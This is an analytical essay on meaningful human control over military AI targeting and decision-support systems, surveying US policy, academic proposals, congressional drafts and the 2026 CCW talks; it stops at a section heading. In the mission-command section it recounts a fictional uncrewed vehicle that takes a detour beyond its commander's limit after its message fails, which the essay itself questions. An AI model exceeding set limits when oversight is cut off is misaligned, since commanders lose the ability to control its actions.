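Putting a well-informed analyst in a targeting chain takes time and staff, and people who study military AI disagree about whether armies should have to do it. American officials think a responsible commander's decision under existing law is enough. Several lawyers and campaigners want control to cover the data, the target list and the pace of work as well. A group of mostly Australian researchers would have commanders direct machines much as they direct subordinates. One philosopher thinks a weapon nobody is watching can be under better control than a program that only gives advice. An AI scientist thinks language models are too unreliable for targeting, no matter who approves the result.

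Much of the argument began with autonomous weapons, so some of these positions apply to decision support only by extension.

### A responsible decision under existing law

The United States holds that the law of war already demands human judgement where an attack needs it, and that fixed rules about human involvement could make attacks worse. In March 2026, its delegates to the CCW talks rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They have also argued that states interpret phrases about control differently and that the law does not require any of them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

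The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) makes a longer version of the argument. It starts from the idea that force should do what the commander intends. An attack on an authorised target can still go against that intention, for example if the two sides agreed on a ceasefire after the commander gave the order. On this view, control over a machine matters only if it helps to carry out the intention, and sometimes a person can do that better with less control. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

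The same paper separates control from judgement. An operator can control every part of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if they approve recommended strikes by reflex. Software that handles routine tasks may give the operator more time to understand the situation. The American government therefore prefers reviews, testing and training to fixed international standards, which it expects new technology to make obsolete soon after states agree on them. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) added that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties and make possible violations easier to investigate.

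Palantir also places the decision with its customers. Louis Mosley, who heads the company in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that responsibility for using Maven's output must always remain "with the military organisation". He also said there is always a human in the loop, according to MyJoyOnline. Mosley has a commercial reason to say this, since it limits what his company is responsible for, but he is right that a supplier should not decide whom an army attacks.

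Analysts quoted in the same article objected that Maven leaves little time for "meaningful verification". Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, raises a more basic problem. An officer using a program that only displays information can work out which people or objects are lawful targets, but a program that produces a target profile has already picked out the features that count, and these may have little to do with the law. For instance, civilians who join in the fighting lose their protection only while they take part. A profile built from phone contacts and past movements does not show what a person is doing now, so officers who see only the profile cannot make the legal judgement, however much time they have.

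The word "appropriate" in the American standard gives an inspector no way to tell when a review has become too quick or too poorly informed. This is a problem in practice even if, as American officials could fairly argue, approving by reflex already falls short of the standard and armies need only apply it properly. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, who wrote the Lieber Institute post, accept that the American approach offers real flexibility. But they think the reports from Gaza show how quickly a flexible standard can turn into nominal oversight when the list of targets is very long. They recommend minimum review procedures, systems that are easier to explain, and stricter control for high-risk functions. The Pentagon could adopt all of these without a treaty.

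The American examples also apply to some tasks better than others. The Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot missile systems shoot at incoming missiles, which move in a way that few civilian objects do. Recognising a missile in flight is much easier than judging what a building is used for. Even so, Patriot has shot down friendly aircraft, and the United States draws lessons from those cases in the same paper that lists Patriot among the systems for which less human involvement may be better.

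### "Extended" control over data and pace

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, who used to work mainly on autonomous weapons, adapted a five-level scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019). On the first level, a person selects the targets and starts any attack, and on the fifth a program does both. On the second level, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them, while on the third the program selects the target and a person must approve it. Maven's ranked list could belong on the second or third level, because officers can use the same software and screen in either way. An officer who compares ten entries is choosing a target, but one who reads only the top line and clicks is approving the program's selection.

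With a third scholar, they have since tried to define what that officer needs. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, adapt a test that the ICRC wrote for autonomous weapons. In their version, the people who decide must be in a position to do four things:

- assess whether what the system has perceived is true;
- form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendations;
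- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them;
- filter the information and advice.

A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders longer to think. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so somebody has to check the software's answer. If the software saved three minutes and the check took five, leaders would have two minutes less to think than without it.

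Amoroso and colleagues think that in Gaza, by contrast, commanders created the time pressure themselves. They cite an anonymous Israeli source who told the magazine +972 that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. They also say that organisations blame an officer who wrongly overrides the software, while an officer who follows bad advice can blame the software. This makes approving the software's advice safer for the officer's career, even if the officer doubts it.

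*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing, argues that attackers are legally required to take all feasible precautions, and that what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. But an army that chooses software that shortens the time for checking, it argues, should not be able to use the lack of time as an excuse. The briefing also calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to ensure, among other things, that the speed and scale of such systems stay within what their users can mentally handle.

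In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), Zena Assaad, an engineer, and Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer, argue that control should start much earlier than the approval screen. They divide a system's life into planning, design, development and deployment, and want legal requirements to shape all four. They also want lawyers to review a system again when its use changes. Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video, and operators who experimented with it later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that approval of the first use should not cover the second.

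One objection is that speed can benefit civilians as well as soldiers, since a launcher that an army finds too late may fire at a city. American delegates also object that fixed standards would restrict their forces against enemies who accept no such limits. A broad moratorium could also interfere with useful checks, such as the warning about inconsistent intelligence that engineers added to Maven after the strike in Minab. Human Rights Watch would probably allow a warning that only stops strikes, because its proposal concerns AI as the *basis* for a decision. But the army would have to separate the warning from the rest of the platform.

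Supporters of extended control do not ask one officer to check everything either. Amoroso and colleagues want armies to divide responsibility clearly along the chain, which is more realistic. Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning, because it comes from press reports that the Israeli military disputes and from psychological research in other fields. They have not tested whether their proposals improve decisions.

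### Command in place of control

Adam Hepworth, Assaad and two colleagues (2026) think the word "control" is a mistake. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army that NATO has adopted as its general philosophy of command. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result wanted and the limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The paper would apply this to machines, so that people keep command and AI supports them with much of the control.

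One argument against close supervision is based on how armies work. Close supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it sacrifices much of the speed that makes autonomous machines useful. Armies also hold commanders responsible for what their units do without expecting them to supervise every act. Under this model, a machine that receives a mission may delegate parts of it to other machines, so a machine-to-machine loop would be a normal way of carrying out an order.

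A fictional rescue shows how this might work. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot reach him, and the commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes. The commander picks the one with partial cover and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

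Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success because the vehicle served the purpose of the mission. But it exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it. With a wounded man on board, that was probably the right choice. A targeting program that loosened its limits whenever the link failed could nominate buildings the commander had meant to exclude. It is safer for a targeting program that loses contact to keep its limits or stop.

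Mission command also depends on a shared understanding between commander and subordinate. Researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge in their review of research that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". A human subordinate can ask what an order means, refuse it if it is unlawful and stand trial for carrying it out. Each time a machine passes part of a mission to another machine, a limit can get lost, just as the date of the last check disappeared from the summary of Building 12.

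Before the vehicle in the story leaves, it gives the commander a "back brief", repeating the mission, the route and the main limits. In a loop, each program could do the same before it starts work, and ordinary software could compare the limits it lists with those in the original order. That would catch a missing limit, but not one that the program repeated correctly and then misapplied.

Larry Lewis, who directed a centre on AI at the American research organisation CNA, has also argued for looking beyond the last decision. According to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship*, he said that broader human involvement may be better than having people decide the final engagement. The ICRC takes a position between the two camps. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate says that the law requires people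 to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. That demands more than a general statement of the commander's intent.

### Limits set before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood accepts that meaningful human control is necessary but denies that it requires anyone to watch or approve an attack as it happens. Wood (2026) argues that such a requirement amounts to a ban, because it would rule out fully autonomous weapons by definition, along with some missile defences that armies have used for decades. Singapore's delegate made a similar point at the United Nations talks, saying that nobody could usefully intervene against a threat that arrives within seconds.

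In Wood's main example, a soldier wants to destroy the tanks in one area with a weapon that finds its own targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. The weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The soldier can keep it away from farms and building sites, launch it at night when few farmers are working, limit its range and set it to switch off after an hour. The soldier can also set it to attack only when several sensors agree. Wood considers the weapon an extension of the soldier's will if the soldier understands it and sets these limits carefully. It may still hit a bulldozer, as a grenade may hit a civilian the thrower could not see, but he does not think an unwanted result proves a lack of control.

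Human Rights Watch (2025) rejects control that people exercise only in advance. The person using a weapon has to judge at the time of the attack whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and the facts may have changed since somebody set the limits. For example, a family fleeing the fighting might spend the night beside the tanks. Wood replies that artillery, mines and long-range missiles carry the same risk, and that longer delays call for stronger precautions. This argument works well when the limits cover one empty field for one hour, but hardly any set of limits could anticipate what the weapon would meet in a whole town over a week.

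Wood judges decision support more harshly than autonomous weapons. He calls it the typical "will-offloading" system because the person's thinking starts from the system's recommendation. People who come to trust the software more than themselves may hand over the decision while believing that they made it. He adds that good design and training can prevent this.

It is more useful to ask whether a person chose the kind of target before the machine proposed one than whether the system is an autonomous weapon or decision support. An officer who asks a chain of programs to find a certain type of radar in a certain valley has chosen the kind of target, while one who asks what to strike next has left that choice to the programs. Wood considers the difference between the two kinds of system fundamental. He argues that whoever launches an autonomous weapon must think through the whole engagement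 beforehand, while the user of decision support comes in only after the machine has made its proposal. This contrast is too sharp, because a soldier can launch a weapon on its default settings without much thought, and a commander can set narrow limits for a program that recommends targets.

### Too unreliable whoever approves

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, thinks the debate about oversight distracts from the quality of the technology. In March 2026, *Key Questions on the Role of Technology in the Expanding Middle East* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026) published her statement that language models invent facts, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and cope poorly with situations unlike those in their training data. War produces many such situations. She also sees little practical difference between autonomous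 weapons and decision support, because the difference is often a person who tends to accept what the machine proposes. She argues that if Anthropic considered its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they were also too unreliable for decision support.

Her figure of 50 per cent is a poor guide to error rates in targeting, because she names no test for it and error rates vary greatly with the model and the task. A model that often invents answers to obscure questions may still accurately summarise a document in its prompt. Models have also improved since she gave the figure. Her comparison with autonomous weapons holds only if the reviewer catches almost no errors. A reviewer who catches half of them halves the number of wrong strikes. People also make mistakes without language models, as the old database entry in Minab shows.

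But Khlaaf's argument does not depend on the 50 per cent figure. Engineers who build safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, have to show that failures are rare before anyone relies on the system. To be 95 per cent confident that a chain makes a dangerous error in fewer than one case in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 realistic cases without such an error. A department that wants to use each new model within 30 days of its release could hardly run that test in time. Anyone who uses a language model for nominations therefore has to accept much weaker evidence than engineers usually demand.

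This argument applies most strongly to steps where a false sentence could put a building on a target list, because no calculation can show whether, for example, a school has moved into a former barracks. It is weaker where ordinary software can check the answer, such as whether a route proposed by a language model is too long for the fuel available.

In the same article, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment questions whether an AI tool should assess attacks it helped to plan. According to press reports, AI models also evaluated strikes after they were carried out. In a loop, the assessment also affects later attacks, so a model that wrongly classifies a target as still standing could cause a second strike on it.

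### Can advice settle a decision?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that an AI's recommendation can settle a decision even when a person formally makes it. The 2018 American paper concedes this in its example of an operator who approves by reflex, and Wood and Amoroso's group describe the same danger. They disagree about how common it is and whether it calls for new rules.

An army could measure how much a recommendation sways its officers. Suppose 200 officers receive the same file on a building, and the software recommends an attack in only half of the copies. If 90 of the 100 officers who see the recommendation approve the strike, and 30 of the other 100 do, the recommendation alone has raised approval by 60 percentage points. The army should run the test with both lawful and unlawful targets. Useful advice would raise approval a lot for lawful targets and hardly at all for unlawful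 ones. If approval rose equally for both, the officers would be following the software without telling its good advice from its bad.

The existing experiments on automation bias suggest that the result would depend on what else the officers could see.

### Does more human involvement reduce harm?

Adding a person to a chain helps only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the person corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly changes. The person reduces the number of errors if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*.

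Suppose a person reviewing 1,000 plans corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils 2 per cent of the good ones. If 100 plans are wrong, the person corrects 50 and spoils 18, which is a clear improvement. If only 30 are wrong, the person corrects 15 and spoils about 19, which is slightly worse than no check. American officials are therefore right that more human involvement can do harm, particularly where the software is very accurate and people are not.

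But this formula treats all errors as equal, which is reasonable for routes and timetables but much less so for targets. Refusing a lawful target usually delays a strike, whereas approving a school as a target can kill everyone in it. A check may be worth having even if it refuses several lawful targets for each unlawful one it stops.

### Does responsibility require understanding?

The American government says commanders and operators remain responsible whatever the machine does. Hepworth and colleagues place accountability with the military unit as a whole. Wood argues that users must understand a system well enough to foresee what it is likely to do. Human Rights Watch adds that officers cannot apply the law properly if they cannot see how unreliable the software's conclusions are, because they have no way to test the picture of the situation they are judging.

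These positions partly answer different questions. An army can decide in advance who will answer for a strike, and that person need not understand any of the software. But preventing a wrong strike does require knowledge. No one person needs to understand every step. A commander can rely on a chain of programs, as the F-16 pilot relied on other people's checks, if someone understands each step and how the steps fit together, and if those people tell the commander about the weaknesses that matter. If nobody does, naming a responsible officer determines who is punished for a wrong strike but doesn't help prevent it.

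### Six requirements for a machine-to-machine loop

The proposals on both sides can be turned into practical requirements, although most of their supporters wrote about single systems rather than programs that prompt one another.

| Requirement | Who proposes it | Main cost | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval points before consequential steps | Amoroso and colleagues would slow down high-stakes decisions; Assaad and Dorsey want human control at every stage of targeting | Minutes per target and trained staff | No known test in a targeting loop |
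| Independent sources for the reviewer | Targeting experts who suggest comparing targets with public maps; it also follows from the first part of the "extended" control test | Time to search, access to other data | Indirectly, in experiments where people could see for themselves |
| A limit on pace | Human Rights Watch | Fewer strikes or more reviewers | No known test |
| Visible uncertainty | Amoroso and colleagues want output that people can interpret and warnings about over-reliance | Little time, but careful testing | Partly: more detail made Israeli personnel readier to accept software's information |
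| Power to refuse without penalty | Assaad and Dorsey want people to keep the authority to question and override; the protection from penalties answers the bias in blame | Some lawful targets delayed or lost | No known test |
| A named person for each stage | Amoroso and colleagues | Staff, training and records | No known test |

Requiring approval after every step would nearly halt the loop, so the army has to decide which steps are consequential enough to need it. A reasonable rule is to require approval before a program uses an uncertain conclusion as fact, before a building or person is added to the target list, and before a damage report leads to a new target nomination. Maven already has one such approval point, where analysts check the vision models' labels.

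An independent source, such as a recent photograph or a public map, has to come from outside the chain.

The display has to show the uncertainty of the whole chain, and its confidence figures have to be accurate. Testers can check the figures by collecting all the labels given 70 per cent confidence and checking whether about 70 per cent of them are correct. Human Rights Watch notes that a system can also be opaque for reasons unrelated to the model, such as secrecy, missing documents or the way its components interact. The reviewer's screen should therefore give the source and age of each important fact as well as a confidence figure.

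To protect reviewers' ability to refuse targets, commanders would have to stop judging them by how many targets they approve. Commanders could include some targets they know to be wrong among those under review, then judge reviewers by how many of these they reject and how many good targets they approve.

The person named for each stage needs the authority to stop it and the knowledge to see when it is going wrong. Amoroso and colleagues want training that teaches people to question the software as well as operate it, partly because people tend to accept advice that fits their existing stereotypes. The person named for a stage could also ask for a new legal review if officers started using a program for a different purpose. The Pentagon's directive already requires weapons to have an interface that trained operators can easily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and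 off. Extending those rules to decision-support software would be a modest change.

### What the requirements would cost

Suppose each target passes two ten-minute approval points in the middle of the chain and a half-hour final review, for a total of 50 minutes of human work. At the Iran campaign's average pace of about 340 targets a day, that is 283 hours of work a day, or 12 people on duty at any hour, which takes 36 eight-hour shifts. If Palantir's claim in The Stack is even roughly true, Maven can match the old targeting cell of 2,000 people, and 36 checkers would be less than 2 per cent of that number.

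The number of qualified people would set the limit on pace. A commander who wanted to strike 1,000 targets on the first day would need 35 of them on duty at all times, or have to start the work earlier and check again shortly before the attack that nothing had changed.

Delay is the more serious drawback. A truck with a rocket launcher can drive 33 kilometres in 50 minutes at an ordinary speed of 40 kilometres an hour, so the full procedure would often be useless against it. A delay of 50 minutes would rarely matter for a building that has stood for years. An army could therefore require all the checks for fixed targets and, for moving ones, rely more on limits that a person has set beforehand, such as the type of vehicle, the area and the hours. This fits the American argument that one level of human involvement cannot suit every case, but it also means that an army could not cite urgency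 as a reason to skip the checks before most strikes on buildings.

The army could test these requirements in an exercise before using them in a war. Two teams would work through the same simulated campaign, one with the requirements and one without. Both would face the same planted errors, including outdated records that look normal on the screen. Observers would count the wrong targets each team approved, the lawful ones it missed and the time it took. They could then remove one requirement at a time to find out which prevent errors and which only add delay.

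## What states have agreed and refused

No binding international rule deals specifically with software that recommends targets. The general law of war applies to the people who use such software, and several narrower rules and declarations cover parts of the chain. But officials wrote most of the detailed rules for weapons, so a program that only gives advice often falls outside them. In early December 2026 the position was this:

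| Rule | What it covers | What people have to do | Does it bind? | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Check in advance whether their use would be illegal | Yes, for states that have joined the protocol | Disputed |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | Design them so that people can exercise "appropriate" judgement | Inside the Pentagon, which can rewrite it | Only as part of a weapon system |
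| US defence bill for 2027 | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Supervise systems, be able to stop them, keep records (Senate committee draft) | Not yet law | Yes, in the House committee draft |
| CCW instrument | Lethal autonomous weapons | Nobody has written it yet | Undecided | Probably not |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 | Military AI in general | Obey international law and keep people responsible | No | In general terms |
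| Summits on responsible military AI | Military AI in general | Keep people responsible | No | In general terms |

### Is advice a "means or method of warfare"?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. They do not have to publish their findings. Most states have joined the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons.

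An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a legal review. It is less clear whether decision-support software does, especially when it is one component of a larger system, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The ICRC argues that software built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare, and that software influencing how forces use their weapons is a "method". By that argument, the program that put the warehouse second on the officer's list would need a review even though it could not fire anything.

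The ICRC's reading is hard to apply because almost everything a headquarters uses influences how forces use weapons. New maps and spreadsheets of ammunition stocks do, but no army sends them to its lawyers as new methods of warfare. States have not drawn a line between software that needs review and software that doesn't. A workable one might be to review software that nominates, ranks or describes targets and exempt software that only stores or displays what people have entered.

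Even if everyone accepted the ICRC's reading, the review would be harder than one for a missile. The same ranking program could be acceptable if each reviewer has half an hour and a second source, but endanger civilians if each has twenty seconds and one screen, so the lawyers would have to examine staffing and procedure as well as code. They would also have to decide what counts as "new". The Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release, so a review done only when the army first adopted the chain could soon be out of date.

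Blanchard and Bruun explain why rules for weapons do not transfer easily to software that gives advice. Limits set before launch, or a switch that stops the weapon, reduce the danger that an autonomous weapon meets a situation its user did not foresee. They do little to help an officer whose legal judgement the software's output has already shaped. That officer needs to be able to challenge, correct or ignore the output.

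The two researchers see wide agreement that soldiers may rely on machines to some degree when they apply the law, and that people must keep some agency in targeting decisions. Nobody has settled how much reliance is acceptable, and no treaty gives a figure or a procedure for deciding. A person who treats a 70 per cent match as a finding about one particular building may be relying on the machine too much.

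### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed public policy on the subject. It requires the U.S. Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Because this is a design requirement, a weapon can meet it even if a hurried commander doesn't exercise the judgement it allows. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. The directive does not define "appropriate" in either place.

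A Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such requirement, as Horowitz has pointed out. An army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements made a similar claim in 2021, saying that department policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was wrong. Such statements may describe what units normally do, but a commander who did otherwise would not necessarily be breaking the directive.

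Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what the operator has selected. If an officer selects six enemy tanks at a crossroads, that formation is a "specific target group", and a weapon that attacks only those tanks is semi-autonomous. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so if the officer tells the weapon to attack any tank of that model in a valley, the weapon is autonomous, even though a person chose the model and the valley.

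That difference determines whether the weapon needs the extra reviews. If it does, the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it twice, with the research chief before formal development and with the acquisition chief before fielding. The weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or intended setting change substantially. Supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable AI measures in the defence act for 2026.

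Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are. Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks and not radically different from the 2012 version.

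The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore excludes a drone that only watches and, ordinarily, a program that only recommends. Chains of advising programs tend to lack several of the safeguards that the directive requires for weapons. Weapons it covers must use data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Testers must examine later changes to confirm that safety features still work, and somebody must watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests. If the department classed Maven's targeting functions as part of a weapon system, as General Donahue's description of Maven would suggest, those duties would apply to them.

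CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, whatever drone or missile delivers the force. The proposal would bring much more of the chain under review. But its wording refers to software that decides, and the Pentagon has always answered that people decide. Unless a new definition also named software that nominates or ranks targets, the department could go on treating such programs as advisory.

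### The update that was due in September

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It did not prescribe new wording on human judgement. The update's stated purpose is to have the Pentagon adopt AI deliberately, without bypassing commanders' authority.

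The department had reportedly not published the updated directive by late September, and it is unclear whether the department has finished it since. The latest version known to be public dates from January 2023, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the update keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or whether it covers targeting software.

Other parts of the memorandum could affect decision support more than the directive does. It ordered a separate policy, also within 90 days, on the use of AI in national security systems generally, not only in weapons. It also called for standard methods of testing such AI within 120 days, and for a classified annex. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". For a machine-to-machine loop, a strict reading would require that somebody be able to watch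 the intermediate steps and stop them, but under a loose reading, correcting the database after a mistaken strike would also count.

The yearly review partly addresses the American complaint that fixed standards soon go out of date. But it also means the directive gives people outside the department little assurance, because the officials it restrains can rewrite it every year.

### What Congress might add

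On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, making it harder for the department to change. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft also begins to define the phrase that the directive leaves undefined. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and fall back on manual control. The system would have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of its "target selection data and logic".

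In the hypothetical case of Building 12, that last requirement would have preserved a record of the step at which the language model dropped the date of the last check. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because an officer who rejects a wrong target has found a fault in the chain before anyone is harmed. There is currently no public evidence that the next unit would hear of it.

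The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It makes the office for operational testing responsible for checking that they work, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee did not include that ban, so the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

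Liang describes the House committee's draft, approved on 5 June, as sparer than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon. However, it addresses decision support more directly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require the department to extend the directive to mission planning, because lawmakers were concerned about AI that generates target lists and operational plans. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The Senate draft has more detail on what the rules for planning software should be.

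In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, two Democrats and a Republican, introduced a bill with a simpler test. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill is meant to ensure that a human makes the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force. The bill would close a gap in the directive, which permits autonomous weapons that pass review. It would do much less about the steps before the final decision. In the Building 12 case, the duty officer made the final decision, but approved it after twelve seconds on the basis of an incorrect sentence.

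None of these provisions was in force in early December. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a full text of the defence bill dated 8 December, still needed the approval of Congress and the president's signature.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW's member states set up a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016. The group works by consensus. Its working draft came to include the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined "judgement", the word the Americans preferred, with "control", the word most other states wanted. "Context-appropriate" left open how much of either a given attack would need. The compromise broke down in March 2026, when the American delegation rejected the word "control".

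In September the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down. A passage on human review of targets selected by AI had reportedly been removed at the urging of the United States and Russia. It was the most important part of the draft for decision support. If a person has to review each target that a machine selects, the debate extends beyond weapons that fire by themselves to whether the person's review is real, which is also the problem for an officer working from a ranked list.

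The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Most states arrived wanting a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The wording changed as the week went on:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
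| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

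The sequence comes from Løvold, who writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which favours a treaty. He blames both countries but attributes the last changes to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations. Under the final text, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The choice of verb may matter less than the argument over it suggests. A UN committee with a mandate to "elaborate" a treaty produced the convention against cybercrime, and Russia itself had sponsored the resolution that created the committee. The more important losses were the word "protocol", which would have made the result a treaty, and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have required it to forbid something.

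Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the mandate runs through 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. That decision will again need consensus, so any state that allowed the drafting to begin can still prevent the text from becoming law.

Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, in line with its view that good national reviews and training do more than fixed international standards. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the opposing states, which held that the laws of war were not written with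 automated targeting decisions in mind.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 parties, so under an ordinary two-thirds voting rule the proposal would have needed 86 votes. It would have had a good chance of passing, although the count comes from a campaign and some states that were open to negotiations might not have voted for a treaty.

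Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". He has a point, because the group's previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" *elements* of an instrument, and it now has to produce the instrument. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states which want such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as a group of states did in 1997 when they agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. Neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than consensus would allow, but it would not bind those two countries, which resisted hardest in Geneva.

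The new instrument would probably still not cover decision support, because an officer's approval of each target counts as human intervention. A campaigner's statement after the conference mentioned "AI in the targeting cycle", which suggests that treaty supporters see the connection, but the mandate does not require the group to address it.

### The separate track on military AI

Since 2023 states have also discussed military AI as a whole, in forums whose scope clearly includes advice and planning. These discussions have covered more of the chain of AI systems but have produced nothing binding.

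The UN General Assembly addressed military AI and its effects on peace and security in resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024. States agreed there, as they had in the CCW group, that international law applies to these systems and that people remain responsible for them. The UN secretary-general then collected views, including a submission from the ICRC in April 2025 and one from Bode and colleagues on decision-support systems. A further resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, so states have no legal duty to follow them.

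The first summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) was held in The Hague in 2023. The second, in Seoul, produced a "blueprint for action" in September 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the outcome, and the United States and China were not among them. The United States had promoted its own voluntary Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy in 2023. Its refusal to endorse another voluntary text in Spain suggests that the Trump administration's objections extend beyond binding treaties.

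On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His appeal covered AI in general.

### Where rules for advice could come from

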